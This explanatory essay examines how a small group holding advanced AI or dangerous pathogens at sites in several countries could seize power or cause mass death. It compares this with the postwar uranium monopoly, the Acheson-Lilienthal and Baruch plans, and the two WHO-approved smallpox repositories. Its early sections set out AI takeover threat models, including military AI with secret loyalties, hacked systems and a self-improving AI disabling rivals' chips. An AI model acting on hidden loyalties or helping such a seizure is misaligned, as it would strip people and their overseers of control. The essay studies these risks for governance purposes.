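# Control of dangerous biological and AI technology by a small group across several countries

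## What the scenario is and how it could become a catastrophe

A small group of people could control a dangerous technology through laboratories, plants or data centres in several countries. The technology could be advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or biological agents and methods that could be used in weapons. The group might be the leaders of one AI company, the directors of a project that several governments own, or the heads of a few separate laboratories who have agreed on a common plan. Each host government has authority over the sites on its own soil, but none sees the whole operation or can shut all of it down.

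Control is concentrated when a few people can decide what happens with a capability and the people affected cannot stop them. "A few" here means anywhere from one person to several dozen, few enough to act in secret or without asking anyone outside the group.

People who write about AI-enabled coups see concentrated control as the danger and more independent holders as part of the solution, while those who write about biological weapons mostly worry that too many people will get the means to kill. Since the same AI models could serve both a coup and a weapons programme, a measure against one danger can make the other worse.

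### Weights, chips and the words for powerful AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one produces model weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. Compute means the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Weights and compute pose opposite problems for a government that wants to keep control of them. An insider can copy weights and send them abroad while the original stays in place, whereas a large data centre uses as much power as a town and cannot be moved. Pathogens are more like weights, because a vial is small enough to move easily and its contents can be grown to produce more.

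Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, though authors set the bar at quite different levels. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which top AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance that it could automate all human occupations by 2116. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Meta's chief AI officer wrote in November 2026 that it "is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Most arguments about small groups seizing power depend on AI getting at least close to that level, but the arguments about pathogens do not.

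### Three forms of the scenario

In the simplest form, a single company or state owns and runs all the sites, including those abroad, and the host governments have only the powers that any state has over a business on its territory. In the second, several states jointly govern one project, and the small group consists of their delegates and the project's managers. In the third, a few separate holders of the technology, each with its own site and staff, act together without a common owner.

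Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described two of these to his employees as possible "endgames" for superintelligence, according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (October 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. In one, the main AI laboratories merge or channel their research through an international consortium, which supplies frontier models to the participating nations. In the other, a single developer builds a self-improving AI, grows richer than all its rivals and disables the chips they depend on (reportedly, to "melt everyone else's GPUs"). Altman called that outcome terrible. He reportedly prefers to keep the laboratories separate, under an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

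Control could be shared among only a few separate holders. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Such a large combined share means that very few people would need to agree on a common plan, though it is not evidence of collusion.

Each form of control faces different checks. A single owner can act fastest, but its home government can act directly against its leaders. Having several governments in a joint project is a real check, but it protects only the people of the countries that joined. Separate holders depend on one another's silence, and any of them can back out or reveal the arrangement.

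### From a lead in AI to extreme concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs try to define what separates a large lead from domination. They use the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough of it to severely disempower a majority of people. The power may be economic, political or military, or it may be power over what people know and believe. The result must also last, as "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

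The definition has three components, and all three have to be present.

- Acquiring power. A laboratory might pull ahead little by little, or within a short time if its AI begins to improve itself, or at once if someone hacks the systems or takes them by force. Unequal access to hardware can do the same work, and three companies already control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.
- Disempowering the majority. The holder has to use the advantage against others. A company whose models keep ministries and banks running could, for example, dictate terms to a government that has no substitute.
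- Entrenchment. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. A ruler with loyal AI systems could do without such people, and so without the risk of a palace coup.

Control by a small group is plausible only because of the last of these mechanisms. In *These Parchment Barriers* (September 2026), Dean Ball, a member of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team writing in his own name, argues that political power has always depended on the cooperation of a great many people. Soldiers and police had to obey, officials had to turn up for work, and taxpayers had to pay. If machines supply the force, run the bureaucracy and produce the revenue, a ruler no longer has to bargain with any of these people. 80,000 Hours makes the same point, noting that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million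 to run. Anyone attempting something on that scale had to persuade a workforce that it was at least acceptable.

The extreme risk Stead and Hobbs describe is global disempowerment, so a dominant market share or a coup in one country would not qualify. 80,000 Hours notes that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so a group that captured one government could still be far from controlling the future. Influence across borders is therefore part of what would turn a national disaster into an extreme concentration of power.

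Work on measuring the concentration of power is less advanced than work on defining it. *PowerBench* (2026), a test presented as related to Stead and Hobbs's work, measures how much AI models help users who seek to shift power, and whether that help depends on who asks. It does not measure how concentrated power becomes as a result.

The definition also covers only AI. A group that held a dangerous pathogen could kill people or threaten to, but it could not use the pathogen to run ministries or replace soldiers. Biological technology alone therefore seems unlikely to keep a group in power.

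### Seizure of power and mass death

Two kinds of harm could follow. The first is a deliberate seizure of power. 80,000 Hours describes an automated military coup, in which someone controls enough military AI systems to take over a state. The systems might be designed to obey an official rather than the law, have secret loyalties (a hidden disposition to serve one person or group), or be hacked. It also describes how someone with exclusive access to the best AI could gain a large enough lead to out-plan an entire country. Such a seizure might kill few people at first, but the fear is that nobody could restrain the rulers afterwards. 80,000 Hours points to the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A government of AI systems might also preserve a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator dies.

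The other kind of harm is mass death through an accident or an attack. A pathogen might escape, an employee might release it, or the group itself might use it. AI adds to this danger if it lets people do biological work they could not otherwise do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for this requires comparing similar people working with and without the AI, and that a better score on a knowledge test does not show that someone can do the work in a laboratory.

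The word "catastrophe" covers both kinds of harm, but its definitions vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its potential. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three extreme endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost all real influence over civilisation's future. A successful seizure of power could lead to permanent disempowerment, while an engineered pandemic could lead to extinction or irreversible collapse, though only if it were far worse than any on record.

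Having several sites can make both deliberate and accidental harm harder to prevent or contain. If a group planning to seize power runs copies of the same AI model in five countries, a police raid on one data centre leaves the other copies running. Each host government may see a lawful facility of modest size, and no official is responsible for assessing all five together. More sites also mean more places where a pathogen can escape or a thief can take something. Safety rules vary between countries, so managers can move the riskiest work to wherever there are the fewest inspectors. After a leak, the local health authority might not know what it was dealing with, because the records are in another country.

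Operating in several countries also puts more people in a position to obstruct the group. Every site has staff, suppliers and neighbours. Every host government has courts and police, and can switch off the electricity. A warning from one country may reach the others. 80,000 Hours lists new data centres in democracies outside the United States among the measures against concentrated power, because more actors could then run AI systems. These arguments are based on incentives and jurisdiction, not experiments. The protection this gives probably depends largely on whether local authorities can control the machines or only receive income from hosting them.

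### The danger on the other side

Spreading a capability widely ends a small group's control over it but gives more people the means of mass harm. Grey and Segerie note that building a dangerous weapon used to take teams of experts and a lot of money. They worry that AI could remove these bottlenecks and allow a single motivated person to build one.

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but it concedes much of this case. Catastrophic misuse of bioweapons would be much less likely if only one actor had access to dangerous capabilities. A sole AI developer would have no rival to race against, and so less reason to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, great powers could no longer go to war with each other. But 80,000 Hours argues that regulation, international coordination and technical work could reduce the same risks without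 a monopoly, and that the struggle to become the monopolist might be more dangerous than open competition. It is unsure whether concentration would, on balance, increase or reduce the other risks from AI.

The bioweapons point is the hardest of these to answer. When many people hold the technology, rivals can resist a holder who wants to rule. That balance of power does little to restrain someone who wants to kill a great many people, and one such person may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

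Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, do not assume that either concentrated or widespread control of these technologies is safe. They argue that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and they rightly expect anyone who claims it leads there to explain how the holder's influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Wide diffusion raises a separate problem, whether anyone can monitor and govern capabilities that so many people have. The paper is a conceptual analysis that estimates no probabilities and tests nothing, so it cannot settle how often such corrections fail.

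### What experts think the odds are

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks from AI, and each expert estimated the severity of only the risks they knew something about. For each of those risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant something like more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a collapse of democracy around the world.

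Experts did this twice. The first set of answers assumed business as usual, with no extra measures against AI risks. The second assumed that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. "Power centralisation" came out close to the top:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures | Experts naming it a top-three concern |
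|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |

The intervals overlap too much to support a ranking of the first four columns. The estimates do suggest that specialists worry about power in a few hands roughly as much as about AI-assisted weapons, which is a problem for proposals that would reduce one risk by accepting more of the other. The experts also expected ordinary measures to help less with concentrated power than with races between developers, where the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 16.6% to 7%. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the firms that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

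Some of the experts behind the 18% may have had inequality in mind rather than anything like a coup, because the category's full name includes "unfair distribution of benefits". None of the questions was about a group with sites in several countries. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and some of the panel had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record, and they present the figures as a summary of what the experts believed, not as calibrated frequencies.

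*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, gives a narrower estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The ranges are wide, and the post describes its inputs as gut estimates. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. Sites abroad could make that much easier or harder, since they might put part of the company out of its government's reach or give it several governments to get past instead of one.

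### Four questions for any case

We can compare a wartime uranium monopoly, a pair of smallpox laboratories and an AI company by asking four questions about each, even though they seem to have little in common.

1. Who can decide alone? Formal ownership is a poor guide. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* (May 2026), describes how the stock-market filings of SpaceX, which has absorbed the AI company xAI, give Elon Musk and other insiders shares with ten times the usual voting power, and Musk a clear majority of votes. At OpenAI a non-profit foundation with a 26% stake can appoint and remove the company's directors, but many of the same people sit on both boards.
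2. Who can stop them? The candidates include staff, boards, rival holders, host governments and the home government. Each needs to know what is going on and also have the means to act. A veto is worth nothing to an official who never hears about the decision.
3. How soon will others gain the same capability? If rivals catch up within months, the small group has little time to entrench itself, and the problem of wide diffusion arrives early. A lead that feeds on itself, because AI speeds up AI research, could last far longer.
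4. What harm could the holder do? The answer has to name a route as well as a worst case. A stock of virus threatens mass death. Control of the AI systems that run an army threatens a seizure of power, and an AI model that is good at both biology and strategy could contribute to either.

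## The wartime uranium monopoly and the 1946 plan for international atomic ownership

On 19 August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec to pool their countries' work on an atomic bomb. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces the text. The two leaders promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give anyone else information about it unless both agreed. They set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to agree on the programme of work and divide up scarce materials, under their governments' control.

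Neither legislature had a say. The treaty record in the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) lists a command paper, a document the government presents to Parliament, dated 1954, eleven years after the agreement. The consent clause gave Britain a veto over the use of the bomb, but when the question came up in July 1945, Britain simply recorded its agreement to an attack on Japan.

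### Buying up the ore

Groves, the American general who ran the Manhattan Project, expected control of uranium to prolong the lead in atomic weapons. He sent geologists abroad and compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the Nuclear Museum. In June 1944 the American and British governments created the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy ore and mining rights around the world. One aim was to keep uranium from the Soviet Union, then an ally. To avoid congressional oversight, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, he deposited $37.5 million for the Trust between 1944 and 1947, and the Trust bought about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide ore from the Belgian Congo in 1944.

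Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (April 1945) that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, its future would be much safer and the chances of preserving world peace would greatly increase.

In December 1945, Groves sent the head of the Combined Policy Committee a secret letter estimating how much of the world's uranium supply the Combined Development Trust countries controlled (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, 1945).

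| Material | Trust countries' share | Where the rest lay |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium from countries already producing it | 97% | No country given |
| Large lower-grade uranium deposits, ready for early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden |
| Large low-grade uranium deposits, usable in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | Soviet Union and Argentina |
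| Thorium | About 65% (India and Brazil) | No country given |

Groves called these figures rough and said complete control was impossible. But he thought Soviet ore was far inferior, and probably unusable unless the Soviet government completely disregarded production costs. Eight days later he told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for his listeners' grandchildren.

### Why the monopoly lasted only four years

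The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949 (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972, *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission). Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, writes that scientists, soldiers, intelligence officers and political leaders had broadly agreed that the earliest probable date was 1953, almost four years too late.

The 97% figure covered only the mines open in 1945, when hardly anyone had had a reason to look for uranium. Groves expected new discoveries in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa, but Soviet geologists found ore in Central Asia, and the Red Army's advance gave Moscow access to deposits in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. Groves had also assumed that a project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Soviet search teams had already found roughly that much uranium oxide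 in Germany in 1945.

The poor quality of the ore also mattered less than Groves had hoped. Mining accounts for only a small part of the cost of a bomb, so a government that badly wanted one could mine ore that no company could mine at a profit. Groves himself had allowed for this when he wrote about disregarding costs. Stalin's government could easily disregard them because it could send prisoners to the mines.

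Espionage also helped the Soviet Union build a bomb, and the Manhattan Project's secrecy kept its own leaders from seeing how much had leaked. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr knew that the Russians had been aware of the project since 1942. He urged full publicity and international cooperation, which Roosevelt and Churchill rejected in September 1944. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to America with the British team, was passing secrets to Moscow. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. Historians usually estimate that the spies saved the Soviet programme a year or two. But the spies could not supply the fuel, and with good physicists and its own ore, the programme would have succeeded later without them.

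The partners also fell out. According to a later State Department summary, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 that full collaboration should continue after the war until both sides ended it. A 1946 draft before the Combined Policy Committee, also in the State Department files, proposed splitting the Trust's ore equally between the United States and Britain. That summer Congress, most of whose members did not know of the wartime promises, passed a law that cut off most of the sharing. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

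### Why inspectors would not be enough

While Groves was assessing ore supplies, other American officials were looking for a way to give up the monopoly. In January 1946 the Secretary of State appointed a committee to study international control, chaired by his deputy, Dean Acheson, with Groves as a member. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, was the physicist among them. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

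Like most people, the consultants first considered a treaty banning atomic weapons, with inspectors to enforce it. They gave up the idea because making fuel for power stations involves mostly the same work as making bombs, with the same ore and plants, so an inspector would have to prove what the operators intended. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such dreary work, and thought that inspectors who did no research would soon fail to recognise new methods. Worst of all, each government would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

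The Acheson-Lilienthal Report considered international control of atomic weapons manageable because making them requires uranium. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of either occur only in special geological conditions, so a control agency would not have to watch the whole surface of the earth.

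### Dangerous and safe activities

The three main problems in making a bomb are getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning either into a weapon. Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of these problems, or could do so after small alterations. This definition covered uranium mines, even though nobody can make a bomb with a mine alone. It also covered enrichment plants, reactors that made plutonium, and research on atomic explosives.

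Safe activities included running small research reactors and using radioactive tracers in medicine. The consultants would also have let countries run large power reactors under some supervision, using "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with other isotopes that make it unsuitable for bombs. They thought a country that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The safe reactors depended on dangerous ones to make their fuel, so about half of all atomic power would have to stay under international ownership.

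Denaturing was the weakest part of this scheme. The State Department published the report on 28 March, and by 9 April Groves had called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to examine how much safety denaturing gave, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium works because anyone who wants a bomb has to enrich it again. But in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, of the general kind that the consultants had hoped would be useless for weapons. A country with a "safe" plutonium reactor would have been much closer to a bomb than they believed. The consultants did expect the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to change, and wanted scientists at the control agency to keep revising it.

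### An authority that owns the plants

The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Governments and companies could do the safe work under licence, using fuel leased from the Authority.

Ownership by the Authority would have made cheating easier to recognise. Under a simple ban, an inspector who found a uranium mine would have had to work out where the ore was going. Under the new plan, any mine not run by the Authority would have been illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light". The Authority's engineers would also have known as much as any would-be cheat, because they would have been doing the most advanced work themselves. Los Alamos National Laboratory, drawing on the historian Alex Wellerstein,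 traces much of this thinking to Oppenheimer.

A government could still seize the plants on its own soil. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend them, because a United Nations guard would be little more than a token against the host country's army. They proposed instead to spread mines, plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a decisive share. If one government seized what was on its territory, the others would know at once, and each could take over the plants on its own territory. The charter would probably have to specify where everything went. Modern proposals to spread a joint project's AI data centres among its member states use the same reasoning.

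The plan would have taken effect in stages. The Authority would first take control of raw materials, then build and take over production plants, and only at the end do research on explosives. The United States would release information as each stage required it. When Acheson's committee forwarded the report, its members estimated that the first disclosures might let a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb finish up to a year sooner. They also pointed out that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start.

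### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as American representative, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Baruch kept the international authority but added swift and certain punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Barnard and colleagues had relied on early warning and left other governments to decide how to respond.

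Baruch also said more explicitly that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once an adequate system of control was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament first. Every country would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and would have three months to destroy any it had, which at the time only the United States did. Each government would then pass laws to punish violations by its own citizens. Committees would work out further controls, and the veto would stay.

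At the end of December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was still a defeat for the plan, because the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, according to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* (2026).

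### Why the negotiations failed

Even without Baruch's additions to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, the two sides would still have disagreed about international ownership. The Soviet proposals included no international owner, and when Soviet diplomats offered periodic inspections in 1947, they still wanted each country to keep its own plants. One explanation for the failure is that the original plan was a fair offer and Baruch wrecked it by asking Stalin to give up the veto over punishment when the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes. That demand gave Gromyko an easy target, but it probably changed less than either side claimed, since punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would have meant war whatever the voting rules were.

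A better explanation is the order in which the two sides had to act. Under the American plan, foreign geologists would survey Soviet territory and an international body would take over Soviet uranium while the United States still had its bombs, its factories and the only people who had ever built an atomic weapon. Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point, which gave Stalin a reason to refuse. The order Gromyko proposed put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs with no reliable way to detect the Soviet programme already under way.

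It is also doubtful how much either government wanted an agreement by then. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. The navy began testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll about two weeks after Baruch's speech. The use of the bomb against Japan had led Stalin to speed up the Soviet project. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two powers had conflicting interests in many parts of the world.

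That verdict seems right for 1946, though, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. If there was a real chance, it was probably earlier. Bohr wanted to approach the Russians before anyone had used the bomb, when neither side had an atomic arsenal to bargain over. Roosevelt and Churchill refused, partly to protect a secret that Soviet intelligence already had. Nobody can say whether Stalin would have responded.

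The monopoly gave the United States little power over the outcome. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. A few American and British officials had controlled the supply of ore, but they could not make the Soviet Union accept an agreement or stop its programme, short of a war that few of them wanted.

### Would the balance by location have worked?

No government ever handed over a plant, so there is no direct evidence of how the plan would have worked, and it can be judged only on its logic. Its strongest argument is that a seizure would warn other countries, because a government could not quietly take over a large plant full of foreign engineers, and everyone would understand what the seizure meant.

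Preventing a decisive lead would have been harder, because countries with equal plants would not have had equal chances in a race to build bombs. In the early years the United States would have had nearly all the people with practical experience of making them, so a general seizure of the plants would have favoured it heavily. Barnard and colleagues expected this advantage to fade as knowledge spread. They wanted stocks of undiluted plutonium or uranium-235 kept as small as possible. These stocks mattered even more than the factories, because a country that seized enough for several bombs could skip the slowest part of the work.

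Alliances would have made it harder to agree on an even distribution of plants. Suppose the Authority had put one plant each in the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union. An American planner might have called that even, while a Soviet planner would have seen four plants on one side and one on the other. Dividing the plants equally between the two blocs would have satisfied Moscow better, but Britain or France might then have had none. If another country seized its plant, countries without one would have had little more than a warning and the hope that an ally would seize its own plant on their behalf.

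A hidden programme could also have upset the balance. The consultants thought the whole effort from mine to bomb was too large to conceal, and with uranium under international control they may well have been right. But the Authority would have needed years to gain that control, and the balance would have been weakest during those years, when Soviet engineers in fact built their reactors and their bomb.

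If governments began seizing plants, the plan called for the others to seize plants too. This would have returned the world to an atomic arms race, but with a more even start and some time to prepare, which is better than a surprise attack. The prospect might have deterred a government that expected to gain nothing by moving first, but not one that thought it could win the race or one whose neighbours hesitated.

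The Authority would have been a small group with sites in several countries. Its managers would have had the only lawful supply of bomb material and the only lawful laboratories for atomic explosives. To avoid too much centralisation, the consultants wanted the Security Council or another United Nations body to oversee the managers much as committees of Congress oversee federal agencies. They also wanted staff from many countries and as much research as possible outside the Authority. The plants would have been weakly guarded, and a host government could have overrun any plant it hosted, so the managers could never have used their monopoly to dictate to the great powers. They might have had more influence over a small country that depended on them for fuel and had no plant on its soil.

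## Smallpox virus held at two laboratories

In the 1970s and early 1980s, dozens of countries gave up the smallpox virus. The virus, called variola, killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century alone (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). Vaccination stopped its natural spread in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories now hold the virus with WHO's approval, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a state virology centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia.

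### How other countries gave up their stocks

In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories held the smallpox virus, often because a hospital or university had kept samples from former patients. WHO asked governments to destroy these collections or send them to one of a few approved centres. It could not compel anyone and had no staff to search freezers, so it largely relied on governments' own reports of what they had and what they had done with it.

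An accident in England made the request more persuasive. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease. She died in September and is the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her mother caught it from her but recovered. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct, but a prosecution of the university failed and nobody has firmly established the route. Before the accident, WHO knew that the laboratory held the virus, and its officials had raised doubts about the building.

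By 1984 only the American and Soviet collections remained. Britain had sent its last samples to Atlanta, and South Africa had destroyed its own. Russia moved the Soviet collection from Moscow to VECTOR in 1994.

Most countries that gave up their smallpox virus lost very little. Once the disease was gone, hospitals had no use for the virus and good reason to fear that it would escape. In 1946, governments expected uranium to provide both electricity and weapons, so a country that gave up its uranium mines would have lost far more.

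The Soviet Union saw a military use for variola, even though it had proposed the eradication campaign in 1958. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its secret biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, later described a military plant that stored tonnes of the virus. Much of this account rests on his word. If he was right, WHO had approved a Soviet collection of vials while the Soviet army held a far larger stock that no WHO official had ever seen.

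### Who approves the research

Scientists who want to work with live variola need WHO's permission and must work at one of the two sites. An advisory committee, which WHO convened in 1999 with members from all its regions, assesses each proposal before WHO's staff approve it. Ten projects on diagnostic tests, vaccines and drugs went through this process in 2018, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019).

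WHO also has rules for the virus's DNA, and it revised them in 2016. They prohibit genetic engineering of variola and any attempt to produce live virus from DNA. No laboratory outside the two sites may hold more than 20% of the genome. These rules are recommendations, and they bind scientists only where a government has written them into its law or safety guidelines.

Other checks have sometimes been stricter than the committee. By 2005 it had approved an American plan to genetically engineer the virus. According to a briefing in People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, other governments objected, and WHO's Director-General reversed the approval. Those governments held no virus, and they could object only because the plan had come before an international body. WHO's membership list for the committee includes representatives of both laboratories, which gives critics some reason to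 doubt its independence from the people it oversees.

### What inspectors can and cannot check

A 2007 resolution of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, requires WHO to send a team to each site every two years. The teams' reports are public, with sensitive scientific and security details removed.

WHO (2018) published a report of a five-day visit to Atlanta in May 2017 that illustrates how the inspections work. The inspectors spent one full day on the high-containment laboratory, its machinery, the specimen store and the isolation hospital. They read manuals, training records and logbooks, and checked the inventory system, which American regulators also verify every year. They chose archived video of staff moving material and compared it with the written procedure. Two people from VECTOR attended as observers, so each custodian sees the other's safety arrangements.

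The team found nothing that needed immediate correction, but it found smaller faults. Trainers had not consistently signed training records. An air-hose connector on the protective suits had repeatedly trapped gloves, and CDC was replacing it. The inspectors also asked for the protocol for testing fumigation in the hospital's patient rooms but did not receive it, so they left that finding open.

The WHO inspectors did not see anyone handle the virus because WHO times its visits for the annual shutdown, after staff have decontaminated the laboratory. Inspectors can then enter areas that are hard to reach when staff are working with live virus. Only two members of the team could go into the long-term store. The team used a European biosafety standard to organise the visit but did not assess whether CDC complied with it.

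WHO has little recourse if a laboratory ignores its advice. It asked CDC for an action plan within 30 days and said that CDC remained responsible for safe storage. WHO cannot fine a laboratory, close it or take away the vials. A visit to Atlanta or Koltsovo, where VECTOR is located, would not reveal any second stock at a military base elsewhere in the country.

The visits have not always been on time either. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists a visit to VECTOR in early February 2019 and no other until October 2023, a gap at least partly explained by the Covid pandemic. In September 2019 an explosion and fire hit VECTOR, and Russian officials said there was no threat of contamination, the South China Morning Post reported. For the next four years, the outside world relied mainly on Russia's own account of the site.

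Inspections have since returned to schedule. A team visited VECTOR in November 2025, and another visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026. The Atlanta inspectors again found nothing that required immediate correction, according to WHO, and again asked for an action plan.

### The Maryland vials and the synthesis of horsepox

In June 2014, staff at a government laboratory in Maryland found 16 old vials with labels or contents that suggested smallpox. CDC tested them and found variola in six, all of it still viable. Asher dates the vials to the 1950s. WHO reported that one of the strains was new to science, so nobody could have noticed its absence from the official collections. CDC sequenced the samples, and staff then destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses.

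The United States had supported the consolidation and guarded its official stock closely, yet it did not know that these vials, which nobody had hidden, were in one of its own cold rooms. It seems unlikely that every other country had searched more thoroughly.

WHO's committee learned in 2016 that scientists had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and a journal published the work in January 2018. The work showed that keeping the smallpox samples in two laboratories no longer guarantees that only those laboratories can have the virus.

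### Destruction postponed since 1993

WHO originally planned to destroy the last stocks of the virus in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, but the United States and other developed countries pressed for a delay. The World Health Assembly has returned to the question many times since.

| Year | What the Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks, with June 1999 as the target |
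| 1999 | Keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them for longer, with no fixed date |
| 2007 | Hold a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Destroy the stocks, on a date still to be agreed |
| 2016 | Review the need for live virus again, in view of synthetic biology |
| 2024 | Keep them, and review the question in 2029 or sooner |

For years, including in 2011, the Assembly reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed and disagreed only about when. In 2024 it instead endorsed keeping the virus, on the committee's advice that research could still help countries prepare for smallpox and respond to mpox, a milder related disease (WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*). No destruction date was therefore pending in 2025 or 2026. The newest meeting report on the committee's page is from November 2024, and the next Assembly review is still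 scheduled for 2029.

One argument for destroying the virus is that two governments keep it, but an escape could reach any country. Hardly anyone under 45 has had the vaccine. WHO holds 2.8 million doses in Switzerland, and four countries have pledged another 27 million. Worldwide stockpiles were estimated at 600–700 million doses in 2019, less than a tenth of the number needed to vaccinate everyone. WHO expects to vaccinate only contacts and responders in an outbreak, so it may need far fewer. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, doubts that countries would share the doses fairly.

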